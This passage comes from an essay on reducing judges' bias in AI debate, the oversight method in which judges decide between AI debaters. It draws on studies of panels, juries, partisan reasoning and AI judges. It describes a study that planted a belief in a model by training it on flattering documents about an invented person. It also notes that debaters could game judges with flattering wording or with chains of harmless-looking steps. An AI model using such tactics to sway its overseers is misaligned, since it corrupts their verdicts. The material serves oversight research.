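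Equal numbers of judges from each camp won't cancel out their leanings if one camp feels more strongly than the other. If the hostile judges' leaning were −3 instead of −1.5, they would vote for A only 8% of the time, and A would win 48% of debates in an evenly split pool. Developers also have to know which division to balance, because mixing Democrats and Republicans would not cancel a leaning that both share, such as their apparent expectation that gun bans fail.

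### How much a larger panel adds

Let *p* be the chance that a judge picks the wrong side, *K* the number of judges on a panel and *r* the correlation between any two judges' errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. The share of the panel that errs will vary from debate to debate, with a variance of

*p*(1 − *p*)/*K* × [1 + (*K* − 1)*r*]

If *r* is 0, the bracket equals 1 and the variance shrinks steadily as the panel grows. Otherwise, dividing *K* by the bracket gives the number of independent judges that would give the same variance. With *r* = 0.3, seven judges are equivalent to 7/2.8, or 2.5, independent ones.

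| Judges on the panel | Worth if *r* = 0.1 | Worth if *r* = 0.3 | Worth if *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 101 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

No panel can be worth more than 1/*r* independent judges, however large it is.

A shared leaning is enough to produce correlations of this size. Suppose A has the better case by 0.5 in half of debates, and B has the better case by 0.5 in the rest. A judge who leans towards B by 1.5 errs in 73% of the debates where A is better and 12% of those where B is better. The errors of two such judges have a correlation of about 0.38, because both judges go wrong mostly when A is better, and seven such judges are worth about two independent ones. If two judges have opposite leanings, the correlation is −0.38. The positive and negative correlations nearly cancel on a balanced panel, which is a stronger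 reason to mix judges with different leanings than to add more judges.

The variance measures only how much a panel's result fluctuates, so enlarging a panel of judges who share a leaning can make it reach the wrong result more consistently. The gains from adding judges also seem to run out early. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, which compared ordinary people's ratings of news with those of professional fact-checkers, found little improvement beyond crowds of 26. Either people shared the remaining errors, or there was little random error left to remove.

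### Crowds, juries and court panels

The arithmetic leaves out that judges who see each other's opinions may change their own. Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, tested this influence where it seemed most dangerous, in groups of only Democrats or only Republicans. They asked factual questions on which the parties tend to differ, such as how much unemployment had changed under Barack Obama. Participants gave an estimate, saw their peers' estimates and could revise their own. According to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019), their answers became 35% more accurate. The two parties' answers also moved closer together, although neither party saw the other's.

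Unlike moral verdicts, estimates of unemployment have a right answer, and people can adjust them slightly towards their peers' estimates without changing sides. A judge who can say only "yes" or "no" can't show colleagues how close the decision was. *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity* reports that people of every political leaning were more likely to improve their judgments of news stories when they exchanged probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Becker also pointed out that participants in the partisan experiment wanted to be accurate, and that a group with other motives might behave differently. Even for estimates, exchange doesn't always help. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect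 of exchange depended on how spread out people's first estimates were and whether a few members had most of the influence.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and his colleagues studied American federal appeals courts, where three judges usually hear a case together. In many areas of law, Republican appointees voted more conservatively, and Democratic appointees more liberally, when both colleagues were appointees of their own party than when they sat with appointees of the other party. A single colleague from the other party often moderated their votes. But on abortion and the death penalty, judges divided by party and hardly responded to whom they sat with. Those disputes are the most like a moral debate, so the result suggests that a mixed panel may balance out fixed opinions without changing any.

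Mixing can also fail if judges discount colleagues from the other camp. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland et al., 2019) found that people turned to the politically like-minded for help with tasks unrelated to politics, even when others were more accurate. Reminders of politics seem to make this problem worse. *Can Social Media Networks Reduce Political Polarization on Climate Change?* (Annenberg School for Communication) describes research in which political images made polarisation more likely when people discussed climate change. Developers could hide panel members' affiliations from each other, although members discussing assisted dying would probably guess them.

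*On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (Sommers, 2006) reports the best-known experiment on racially mixed juries. Sommers showed 200 Michigan adults, most of them on jury duty at the time, a half-hour video of the trial of a Black man charged with sexual assault. They then deliberated in 29 juries of six. Fourteen juries were all White, and fifteen had four White members and two Black ones. Sommers put two Black members on each mixed jury because a lone dissenter often gives in or stays quiet.

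| | Mixed juries | All-White juries |
|---|---|---|
| White members voting "guilty" before discussion | 34% | 51% |
| Facts of the case discussed | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Factual errors | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Errors that nobody corrected | 1.4 | 2.4–2.5 |
| Juries where someone objected to a mention of racism | 2 of 9 | 5 of 5 |

White members accounted for much of the difference. When they sat on a mixed jury, they raised more facts, made fewer errors, and were more lenient even before anyone had spoken. Sommers suggests that they wanted to avoid prejudice and expected to have to explain themselves, but he did not measure either motive.

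The fall in errors is good evidence that a mixed group can make its members more careful. The fall in guilty votes is harder to interpret, since nobody established whether the evidence justified a conviction. Sommers also could not compare the juries' verdicts, because 16 acquitted, 12 failed to agree and one convicted. A post on the *Journal of Politics* blog, *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?*, describes a later mock-jury experiment in which deliberating with more diverse peers changed individual minds but did not clearly change group decisions. For debate judges, the useful effect may come before any discussion, so developers could tell them, before they read the transcript, that they will have to defend their verdict to someone who disagrees.

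Given enough time and shared rules, opposed camps can work together well. In *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) studied teams of volunteer Wikipedia editors. According to a summary by Heterodox Academy, a group that campaigns for a wider range of opinion in universities, politically polarised teams produced better articles than one-sided or moderate teams. Their arguments were longer and more competitive, but also more constructive. These editors chose their own articles and could use Wikipedia's rules on sources to settle disputes, whereas judges of a moral debate have no such rules for the moral part.

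### Requiring agreement across camps

Averaging lets a large or passionate camp outvote the other. The social media company X uses a stricter rule for Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to misleading posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other both rate it helpful. X's software doesn't ask raters about their politics. It models each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

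The software estimates all of these from past ratings and publishes a note only if its general helpfulness is high enough. If one camp loves a note and the other hates it, the last term accounts for those ratings and the note's general helpfulness stays low.

This is close to the formula for a debate judge, with general helpfulness in place of argument quality, *q*, and the last term in place of congeniality, *c*. Separating *q* from *c* takes votes from many judges with different leanings, and even these can separate them only partly. The votes can't reveal a leaning that all the judges share, because the software would count it as helpfulness.

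The simplest version for AI debate uses one judge from each camp. The hostile and friendly judges both vote for A 24% of the time, both vote for B 9% of the time, and split in the remaining 68%. If developers discard the splits, A wins 73% of the unanimous verdicts. That is as good as the result from two neutral judges who agree, because equal and opposite leanings cancel. But the hostile and friendly judges agree in only 32% of debates, compared with 53% for two neutral judges. If the hostile judge's leaning were −3, the leanings would no longer cancel and A would win only 38% of the unanimous verdicts.

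The rule also doesn't change the reward if developers give each debater half a point for a split, since that is the same as averaging the two votes. It changes the reward only if split debates count for nothing, which gives debaters a reason to look for arguments that both camps accept. In the assisted-dying debate, the debater for "yes" might talk less about the right to choose and more about safeguards, which the second judge also cares about.

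Requiring agreement from opponents disadvantages people who are right before others are ready to agree. In 1867 the philosopher John Stuart Mill asked the House of Commons to give women the vote on the same terms as men, and lost by 196 votes to 73. An averaging rule would have given Mill's side a little over a quarter of the reward, while a rule that required the opponents' agreement would have given it almost nothing. His opponents would also have failed to persuade Mill's side, but they didn't need to, because without a verdict women still had no vote. An agreement rule therefore tends to protect the default outcome, which on a moral question may be the injustice under discussion.

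That drawback is less serious for Community Notes. A missing note leaves a post uncorrected, but most notes concern facts that a later note can still establish. But an AI system trained only on moral arguments that every camp already accepts might rarely give anyone a reason to change their mind.

### Panels in AI debate

Carro and colleagues tested panels as well as single judges. To test voting, they took 216 people who had already judged a debate about science, sorted them into 72 panels of three who had read the same debate, and calculated what each panel would have decided. With a simple majority, the panels were right 43.1% of the time on their answers from before the debate and 62.5% on their answers afterwards. Weighting each vote in proportion to the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

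The rise of almost 20 points is the effect of debate on groups' accuracy, so it doesn't show how much judges gained from being grouped. Across the three experiments that supplied the judges, individuals were right about 59% of the time after a debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority 63% of the time, and the actual groups did so at almost exactly that rate. Weighting votes by confidence gave a net gain over the simple majority of only two groups out of 72, which is weak evidence that it helps.

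It may still be sensible for factual questions, because confident judges were more often right. Among judges whose confidence after the debate was at least 75 out of 100, 74% had the right answer, compared with 61% of all judges. Confidence could be a much worse guide on moral questions, where it may reflect how strongly someone is attached to a view. The COVID-19 judges were also least likely to correct the mistakes they were surest of.

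The make-up of a panel mattered far more than how it counted votes. With confidence weighting, panels in which most members began with a true general belief about the topic reached 86% accuracy. Where most began with a false one, debate raised accuracy from 19% to 44%, but the panels were still wrong more often than right.

In one of the three experiments that supplied these judges, participants then discussed the debate in an online chat for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Chatting with two AI models that argued for opposite answers also had little effect. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that chance could easily explain. People who discuss a debate they have just read may only repeat its arguments.

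Carro and colleagues also built panels of three or seven AI judges and instructed each judge to hold a true or false general belief. Some panels used only copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while the diverse panels mixed five models with different invented backgrounds.

| AI panel | Accuracy before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Seven judges, diverse | 58.3% | 64.3% |
| Seven copies of one model | 50.9% | 48.1% |
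| Three copies, free to disagree | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Three copies, required to agree | 49.0% | 44.0% |

Only the diverse panels gained from discussion, and the gain was clear only with seven judges. The copies mostly conformed. In the three-judge panels that were free to disagree, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time and judges in the majority 8%. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Among the copies, minority judges who started with the right answer gave it up more often than minority judges who started with the wrong answer corrected it. The reverse was true in the diverse panels.

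These results fit the arithmetic of correlated errors, but they don't show which kind of diversity helped, because the models and the invented backgrounds varied together. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in diverse panels either. Going from three judges to seven brought no reliable improvement in any type of panel. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, likewise found that combining three of the best small AI judges added only 0.06 percentage points to their accuracy at marking answers to mathematics, science and reasoning problems. Discussion made the judges less accurate in every set-up. These judges could see the correct answer, so they had less to contribute to each other's decisions.

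### AI models as judges

Developers who can't find impartial people might try an AI judge. Rahman and colleagues tested two kinds on COVID-19 claims. Default AI judges were right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about the same as human judges at 70.1%. AI judges that imitated particular people, including their backgrounds and beliefs about the pandemic, reached 78.5%. Rahman and colleagues see this as a sign that such judges could help supervise advanced AI systems.

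However, an AI judge may do well because it already knows the answer. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right scientific statement 85% of the time before reading any debate and 79% afterwards. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, dropped from 72% to 48%. Prior knowledge of this kind can't make a model a good judge of a debate about assisted dying.

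In that study, models imitating believers also didn't always respond to debate as people did. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true general belief, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% after a debate. When they assigned it a false one, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, whereas people with false beliefs had moved towards the truth. GPT-5.2 behaved like Claude, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy when assigned false beliefs rose from 4% to 20%. The researchers had told the models both to stay in character and to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, and the models may have resolved that conflict differently. Whatever the reason, a developer who replaces a pool of people with imitations of them can't assume that the imitations will be equally open to persuasion.

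AI judges have prior beliefs even when they are not assigned any. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked 15 models to rate how persuasive statements were, from 1 to 7. In one example, "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" scored 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" scored 6. Neither sentence contains any evidence, and human raters gave both a 1. Telling the models to judge the rhetoric whether or not they agreed did not remove the difference. Of the high ratings for bare assertions that the team analysed, 88% followed a comment from the model that the statement lacked support.

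To rule out the defense that true statements really are more convincing, the team invented a man called Soriel Anvik, so there were no facts about him, and trained a model on about 1,000 documents that praised him. The model's rating for the bare claim that he was honest rose from 1 to 6, and its rating for one strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Those were among the largest changes, and the average was a little over one point. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect.

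The bias extended to debates. Seven models scored pairs of speeches with the same structure, one for a true claim and one for a false one. For claims about harmful stereotypes, the true side's lead ranged from 0.4 to 2.2 points across models. Asking a model to explain its reasoning first often increased the bias, in one case raising the lead from 0.4 to 2.9.

Favouring the true side is hardly a fault when the aim is a correct verdict, but favouring the model's own view is a problem when that view is mistaken or disputed. In one matched-materials test of a moral claim, Gemma 2 9B gave "Black people should be allowed to own property" a 7 and the same sentence about White people a 1, on the ground that the second sentence perpetuated racism. No sensible moral theory supports both ratings. Zahraei and colleagues trace such results to safety training data that taught models to refuse claims of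 White superiority but contained no examples of refusing claims of Black superiority.

The models in these examples are far weaker than the best of late 2026, and stronger ones may be better at separating agreement from quality. Even so, using an AI judge instead of people replaces many different leanings with one, which comes from whoever chose the training data. A thousand copies of the same model have almost perfectly correlated errors, so they are little better than a single judge.

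### Which commitments count as bias

If developers could find judges with weaker leanings, choosing them would help more than either kind of panel. In the worked example, halving both camps' leanings from 1.5 to 0.75 raises A's chance in a balanced pool from 57% to 61%, close to the neutral judge's 62%. A judge whose leaning is smaller than the better side's advantage will favour that side even if they lean against it.

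Asking people whether they are open-minded is a poor way to find out. American lawyers question potential jurors about bias before a trial, but Sommers cites research showing that people hide attitudes that would look bad and wrongly believe that their biases won't affect them. The questions can still change how people judge. In his own experiment, before deliberating, 47% of participants who had answered neutral questions wanted to convict, compared with 34% of those who had answered questions about racism. The questions about racism could have corrected a bias or introduced a new one, depending on which verdict the evidence supported.

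Watching what people do would be more informative. Developers could give candidates debates with known answers and record how often they abandon a wrong answer they were confident in. They could also give candidates matched cases that differ only in which group is favoured, and see whether their verdicts change. But someone could pass the first test and still be unwilling to change their mind about abortion. Matched moral cases are closer to the work the judges would do, but that test works only if the candidates agree that the feature being varied is irrelevant.

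Open-minded judges don't improve every group. In the model in *Confirmation Bias in Social Networks (2022)*, partisans who listened to others made a less biased consensus more likely in some networks and less likely in others. Listening made it less likely where it left one side's partisan with much more influence than the other's. Screening could unbalance a pool of debate judges in a similar way. If it removed two in five friendly judges and no hostile ones, and the rest leaned as strongly as before, the better side in the worked example would start to lose.

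A test could do this without anyone intending it, because it has to treat some commitments as bias and others as part of good judgement. The judge who nursed her father and the judge who works with disabled people both have strong views on assisted dying, and both views come partly from experience that most people lack. Excluding them would leave a calmer panel that knew less about dying and disability. Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall objected to excluding groups from juries for this reason, saying it deprived juries of "a perspective on human events that may have unsuspected importance".

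American courts exclude people from death-penalty juries if their opposition to execution would stop them from applying the law. In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), the Supreme Court accepted for the sake of argument that this makes juries somewhat more likely to convict, but allowed it anyway. The rule is defensible because a juror's job is to apply a law that somebody else has made. A judge in a moral debate has no such law to apply, and a firm belief that killing is always wrong may be correct, so it can't disqualify someone in the same way.

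A judge who would lose friends by voting "yes" has a reason to vote "no" that has nothing to do with the question, and most people on either side would agree that it shouldn't count. A religious or philosophical conviction is different, because the debate may be about whether it is true. Developers could ask members of both camps to approve a screening test before anyone takes it, which would at least prevent one camp from defining the other's convictions as prejudice. They would still have to decide which camps to consult. In a debate about assisted dying, doctors, churches and campaigners would probably all ask to be consulted, and the people most affected might be too ill to take part.

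## Changing what judges see and what they are asked

Developers who can't agree on which judges to exclude could keep the judges they have and change the task. They could present the evidence differently, ask the judges different questions, or base the debaters' reward on something other than the final verdict. Psychologists have tried most of these changes on people with strong political views, with mixed results.

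### Making the evidence easier to read

In the skin-cream problem, people have to work out the percentages themselves, so anyone who likes their first impression has a reason to stop there. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) tested whether doing the arithmetic for people would reduce the bias. They gave British adults invented data on German towns and asked whether relaxing the rules on Muslim prayer rooms had increased or reduced support for Islamic extremism. They compared people with unusually high and low scores for right-wing authoritarianism, a mixture of authoritarian, conservative and traditionalist attitudes.

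Everyone tried the problem twice. In one experiment, the second attempt came with a paragraph showing how to calculate the percentages. In the other, the percentages appeared in the table. The figures below show, in percentage points, how much more often people were right when the correct answer suited their outlook.

| Help on the second attempt | High scorers, first → second attempt | Low scorers, first → second attempt |
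|---|---|---|
| Paragraph of instructions | 23 → 9 | 18 → 14 |
| Percentages in the table | 33 → 2 | 19 → 13 |

The contrast between the instructions and the percentages is less sharp than Gustafsson and colleagues concluded. They reported that the instructions reduced the bias only slightly and the percentages reduced it substantially. But the second-attempt figures for the instructions can be calculated from the first-attempt results and the averages over both attempts, and they show that the gap among high scorers also shrank a good deal. The instruction paragraph also contained the finished percentages, so the two experiments mostly compared different ways of showing the same numbers. Each result about prayer rooms is based on about 170 people. Nobody saw the problem twice without help, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

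An earlier experiment with easier numbers had reduced the bias only slightly. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that people may still have had trouble turning the numbers into proportions. In another experiment they cite, Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues told people that a law allowing concealed guns would prevent between 500 and 9,000 sexual assaults. Supporters of gun rights tended to think the higher numbers were more likely, while other people tended to think the lower ones were. Adding a graph that showed the middle values as most likely greatly reduced the difference between the groups.

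Developers could easily copy this in a debate by requiring debaters to give figures as percentages with a suitable comparison. In the assisted-dying debate, a debater could show the share of families who reported pressure beside the share in a country where the practice is illegal. That would make the survey harder to misread, but it wouldn't help a judge decide how much pressure is too much. Debaters would also argue over which comparison to show.

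Judges can misread the question as well as the evidence. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe an informal debate between two experts on theoretical computer science. The lay judge sided with the lying expert because the judge had misunderstood the question and the honest expert didn't realise it. In their next attempt, one judge could ask questions throughout, and other judges read the finished transcript.

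### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, argued that people are biased partly because they don't think of possibilities that conflict with what they already believe. They asked some participants to consider, at each step, whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This reduced biased ratings of evidence more than telling participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

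The opponent in a debate already argues the other side, but a judge can dismiss that argument. The instruction is for the judge to apply the same standard to both sides. The judge who called the survey of bereaved families naive would have to ask himself whether he would still have called it naive if most families had reported pressure.

Similar instructions have worked on experts. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just heard. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that this effect was weaker in experts who had first listed reasons why the number might be wrong. The instructions may work less well on judges of moral debates, because few people are as attached to an arbitrary number as they are to their view on abortion.

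More general encouragement to think critically has less support. In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) had 746 people spend ten minutes researching medicine or immigration before they saw a table of data. Some used rbutr, a website that links articles to rebuttals, and the rest searched however they liked. Only 43% then read the table correctly, with no significant difference between the groups, and political bias remained. Everyone did some research, so the experiment can't show whether research helped at all. Some participants also reported that rbutr was hard to use or stopped working.

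Research on a general topic does little to help people interpret a particular table. Connor and colleagues point to another experiment, in which numerate people avoided a common error in probability more often when they had to give reasons for both the right and the wrong answer. A debate judge could similarly write down the best point for each side before choosing a winner.

### Paying for accuracy

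People in experiments usually lose nothing by giving a wrong answer, so some of their bias may come from carelessness or from wanting to cheer for their side. John Bullock and his colleagues reported in 2015 that small payments for correct answers sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions. Paying people to admit they didn't know reduced it further.

Paying judges for accuracy requires someone to know the right answer. On a moral question, developers might instead pay judges for agreeing with each other. Suppose a judge earns $1 if her verdict matches that of another judge chosen at random, and she expects 70% of the others to vote for B. Even if the debate convinces her that A is right, she can expect 30 cents for voting A and 70 cents for voting B, so the payment would train her to predict the other judges' prejudices.

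Paying judges to agree with a panel of ethicists would teach them to imitate ethicists. Paying them for consistent answers to matched cases would at least reward something most people value, but a judge who always voted "no" would earn the full amount. The safest course is to pay only for correct answers to the factual questions in a debate, such as whether a survey included families who had complained. Judges might then read the transcript more carefully, but they might not take the same care with the moral questions.

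### Affirming the judge's identity

If people resist evidence because accepting it would threaten their sense of who they are, reminding them of other things they value might make the evidence easier to accept. Psychologists call such reminders self-affirmation. Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000), in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, tried them on students with strong views about the death penalty. Some students wrote about a trait or value that mattered to them, such as their sense of humour, and others listed everything they had eaten or drunk in the past 48 hours. All then read a report that contradicted their view.

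Among these 72 students, those who had written about a value responded more favourably to the report, but their overall attitude to the death penalty changed no more than the others' did. In a second experiment with 80 students, Cohen and colleagues used a stronger affirmation, telling some students that they had scored in the top 5% on a test of social perceptiveness. Of the affirmed students, 62% moved at least two points towards the report on a seven-point scale, compared with 40% of the rest.

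Their third experiment is the closest to judging a moral debate. Supporters and opponents of abortion rights read a debate between two activists. According to a research review quoted in *Review of studies says you can decrease motivated cognition through self-affirmation*, people normally rated the activist on their own side higher, but writing about an important value greatly reduced this bias. Everyone finished the debate more confident in their views, but confidence rose less among those who had written about a value.

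Later results are much less encouraging. Eight research teams pooled 11 experiments that applied self-affirmation to political questions, including conspiracy theories, factual beliefs and dislike of the other party. They looked for an effect among people the theory expects to benefit, such as strong partisans. On outcomes scaled from 0 to 1, the combined estimate was 0.00, with a margin of error of less than 0.01. None of these experiments exactly repeated the abortion study, so affirmation might still help with debates, but a 2000 study of students is weak evidence for relying on it.

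Affirmation can also do harm. Sherman et al. (2009), in *Affirmed yet unaware*, list experiments in which it made people less open-minded in a negotiation or led them to process information less deeply. In a moral debate, it may be hard to find a value unrelated to the question. Cohen and colleagues left religion and family off their list of values because these might affect views on the death penalty, and both would be just as relevant to assisted dying.

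As an idea for future research, Connor and colleagues suggest using identity differently, by encouraging people to see themselves as accurate and reasonable. Someone who takes pride in being a fair judge would then have something to lose by judging unfairly.

### Asking for explanations

In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people became less extreme about a policy after trying to explain how it would work. They proposed that people become more moderate when they discover how little they understand. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* describes three preregistered attempts to reproduce the finding, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People said they understood the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions remained just as extreme, and they favoured their own side as much as before.

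The same experiments confirmed an older finding that people become more attached to a belief when they have to justify it. Explaining how a law would work is different from giving reasons to support it, but a judge could easily slip from one into the other. Asking judges before a debate why they support or oppose assisted dying would therefore probably strengthen their attachment to that view. Asking them how a doctor would check that a patient was free from pressure seems harmless, and might help them see which claims they need the debaters to explain. Judges can give reasons for their verdict after they have read the debate.

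### Hiding who benefits

Orchestras often have musicians audition behind a screen so that the panel judges only the playing. In a debate about when the police may clear a protest, developers could likewise leave out what the protesters want. In the experiment with the protest film, that detail affected whether viewers thought they had seen threats.

An opposing debater might achieve something similar by exposing a bias. Irving and Askell suggest repeating the résumé experiment with a short debate about each applicant. If a debater argued against an applicant because of their name or what it seemed to imply, the argument might look so obviously racist that at least some judges would reject it. Hiding the name is simpler and doesn't depend on the judge's reaction.

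However, some moral arguments make no sense unless they name the group. Disabled people's experience of being treated as a burden is one of the main reasons offered against assisted dying, and replacing "disabled people" with "group X" would remove that reason as well as any prejudice. Developers can hide only the details that both sides consider irrelevant. If they aren't sure whether a detail affects judges, they can run a matched-materials test.

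Another option is to ask judges to ignore their own position. Rawls proposed choosing the principles of a just society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing one's place in it. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger et al., 2023) tested a version of this in five online studies with 2,508 people. Participants played a harvesting game in which some members of a group were better placed than others, and chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow. Those who didn't know their own position were more likely to tell it to put the worst-off members first, and more likely to stand by their choice once they learned how it affected them.

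The game could hide a player's position because the researchers had assigned it. A judge of a real debate knows her age, health and religion, and can only imagine not knowing them. She could still ask which law she would choose if she might be either a patient in pain or a patient whose relatives wanted the inheritance. This would reduce the influence of self-interest, but probably not of conviction, because someone who thinks killing is always wrong will think so in either position.

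### Ruling on the steps first

Celniker (2022), in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, hid a study's result from some people while they rated its methods. He ran four preregistered experiments with 4,010 people. In the first, participants read about a study comparing murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring American states, where one state in each pair had the death penalty and the other did not. Half of them rated the methods, including whether ten pairs were enough, before learning the result. The other half rated them after learning that murder rates were lower in the death-penalty state in eight of the ten pairs.

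Participants who already knew the result rated the methods 0.26 points higher for each extra point of support for the death penalty on a seven-point scale, so the strongest supporters rated the same methods about 1.6 points higher than the strongest opponents. Among those who didn't know the result, support for the death penalty made no reliable difference. *Of preferences and priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024) found that knowing the result biased ratings in all four experiments, mostly by making people harsher about results they disliked. What people wanted to be true and what they already believed each contributed to the bias.

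Critics of this kind of research, including the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost, argue that it can be rational to rate a study lower because its result conflicts with a well-founded belief. Celniker replies that people who judge evidence this way may never discover that they are wrong, and that an unwelcome result doesn't make a sample smaller. His reply is convincing for features that anyone can check in the description. It is weaker for ratings of how valid the results would be, because a surprising result can be a sign of a hidden flaw, and he averaged those ratings with the others. Debate judges should therefore rate specific, visible features before giving their overall impression.

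Rating the methods first also affected how credible people found unwelcome results and how they revised their beliefs. This matters for training because a better rating of the survey doesn't help a debater if the judge ignores it when giving a verdict.

Moral arguments have steps too, and a judge can consider some of them in a different setting. Before he learns that a debate is about assisted dying, he could be asked whether doctors should respect a patient's refusal of a ventilator if she refuses partly because she doesn't want to be a burden to her family. If he says yes, he can't consistently claim later that the fear of being a burden is enough by itself to invalidate a patient's decision. He might reasonably reply that letting someone die is different from killing them, and the debaters could then argue about that distinction, which is their real disagreement.

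Judges should also say in advance how much each consideration ought to count. Celniker cites research by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen on hiring, in which people gave more weight to experience or education depending on which their preferred candidate had. But judges who follow the news will often guess where a step is leading. Debaters could also exploit the procedure by choosing a series of steps that each sound harmless but together support a bad conclusion. Judges therefore need to be free to revise an earlier answer, as long as they say which one and why.

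### Scoring the change of mind

Developers could also ask judges how confident they are before and after a debate, and reward the debater who changed their confidence. Counting how many judges switched sides gives the less popular answer an advantage. Measuring the change in log-odds avoids that problem, because an argument of a given weight shifts a judge's log-odds by the same amount wherever the judge starts.

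In the example debate, the arguments, fairly weighed, again favour A by 0.5. The sceptic starts at −1.5 and gives the arguments their full weight, while the partisan subtracts 1.5 from A's case. The table also includes a judge with both problems.

| Judge | Confidence in A before | Confidence in A after | Winner on final belief | Change in log-odds | Winner on change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 62% | A | +0.5 | A |
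| Sceptic | 18% | 27% | B | +0.5 | A |
| Partisan | 50% | 27% | B | −1.0 | B |
| Sceptical partisan | 18% | 8% | B | −1.0 | B |

The new score gives the right result for the sceptic, because subtracting the starting belief removes the prior. A debater therefore no longer gains by opening with the answer the sceptic already believes. The partisan's slant remains in the score because it affects how the partisan weighs the arguments, and therefore how much the partisan's belief changes. A debater facing the partisan still gains as much from flattering wording as from an equal improvement in the argument.

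The score can also reward the debater with the weaker case. Suppose a judge has already heard all of A's arguments, weighed them fairly at 1.5, and begins the debate 82% confident in A. B makes one new point worth 0.5, and the judge's confidence falls to 73%. B wins, although the judge still thinks, correctly, that A has the better case. Debaters trained on this score would learn to look for points the judge hasn't heard, whether or not those points matter much. The change in the judge's confidence can show which debater added more to what the judge knew, but developers would need another way to decide which answer the system should give.

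Log-odds also exaggerate small changes near the ends of the scale. Moving from 1% to 2% counts for more than moving from 50% to 66%, and few people can tell 1% confidence from 2%. Limiting answers to between 5% and 95% would help. Judges might still misreport their starting beliefs to help one side. Some of their changes of mind would also fade within months, as most did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of AI persuasion. Developers could ask some judges again later and reduce the reward for arguments whose effect hadn't lasted.

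### A protocol for the assisted-dying debate

The remedies with the best support could fit together as follows.

1. **Rate the methods.** Before learning the question, judges read how researchers carried out the survey of bereaved families, but not what it found. They rate specific features, such as who received the questionnaire and how many replied.
2. **Decide a related case.** They say whether doctors should respect the ventilator patient's refusal, and how much weight they would give to her wishes and to the risk of pressure.
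3. **State a starting belief.** They learn the question and give their confidence in "yes", from 5% to 95%.
4. **Hold the debate.** Two AI debaters argue assigned sides and present their figures as percentages with a comparison. A person who won't give a verdict asks them to clear up anything confusing.
5. **Swap one detail.** Equal numbers of judges from each camp read the transcript. Half of each camp read that the palliative-care doctor is religious, and half that she is not. Judges from both camps have agreed beforehand that this shouldn't matter.
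6. **Consider the opposite.** Each judge looks back at their earlier answers and asks whether they would treat the survey in the same way if it had found the reverse.
7. **State a final belief.** The debaters' reward depends on the average change in log-odds.

Suppose the judge who nursed her father moves from 80% to 85%, and the judge who works with disabled people moves from 15% to 20%. They would have split if they had voted, but each has moved 0.35 in log odds towards "yes", so the debater for "yes" wins without having to tell either judge what they wanted to hear.

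Suppose the second judge falls from 15% to 10% instead. His change is −0.46, so the average is −0.06, close to a draw. The earlier steps give some idea of why he moved. If he rated the survey highly before he knew its result and now calls it worthless, he may be weighing it unfairly. If he still thinks the survey is sound but says that killing differs from letting die, he disagrees about values, and there may be no error to correct.

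The swapped detail is a separate check. If "yes" does much better when the doctor is religious, the reward partly reflects her religion, and developers shouldn't treat it as a measure of argument quality. They would need many judges to tell such a difference from chance.

| Part of the protocol | Best evidence | Use in AI debate so far |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages in tables | Two experiments by Gustafsson and colleagues, without a control group | Untested |
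| Rating methods before results | Four preregistered experiments by Celniker | Untested |
| Related moral case first | No direct trial | Untested |
| A separate questioner | One informal debate described by Irving and Askell | Untested with AI debaters |
| Swapping an irrelevant detail | Many experiments on people, as a way to detect bias | Untested with human judges |
| Considering the opposite | Experiments by Lord and colleagues | Untested |
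| Confidence before and after | Used in many persuasion experiments | Researchers have recorded it, but not used it to reward debaters |

The protocol leaves out self-affirmation and asking judges to explain a policy because neither held up well in later studies. It also leaves out payment for accuracy because most of the judges' work has no correct answer to reward, though developers could add a bonus for factual questions.

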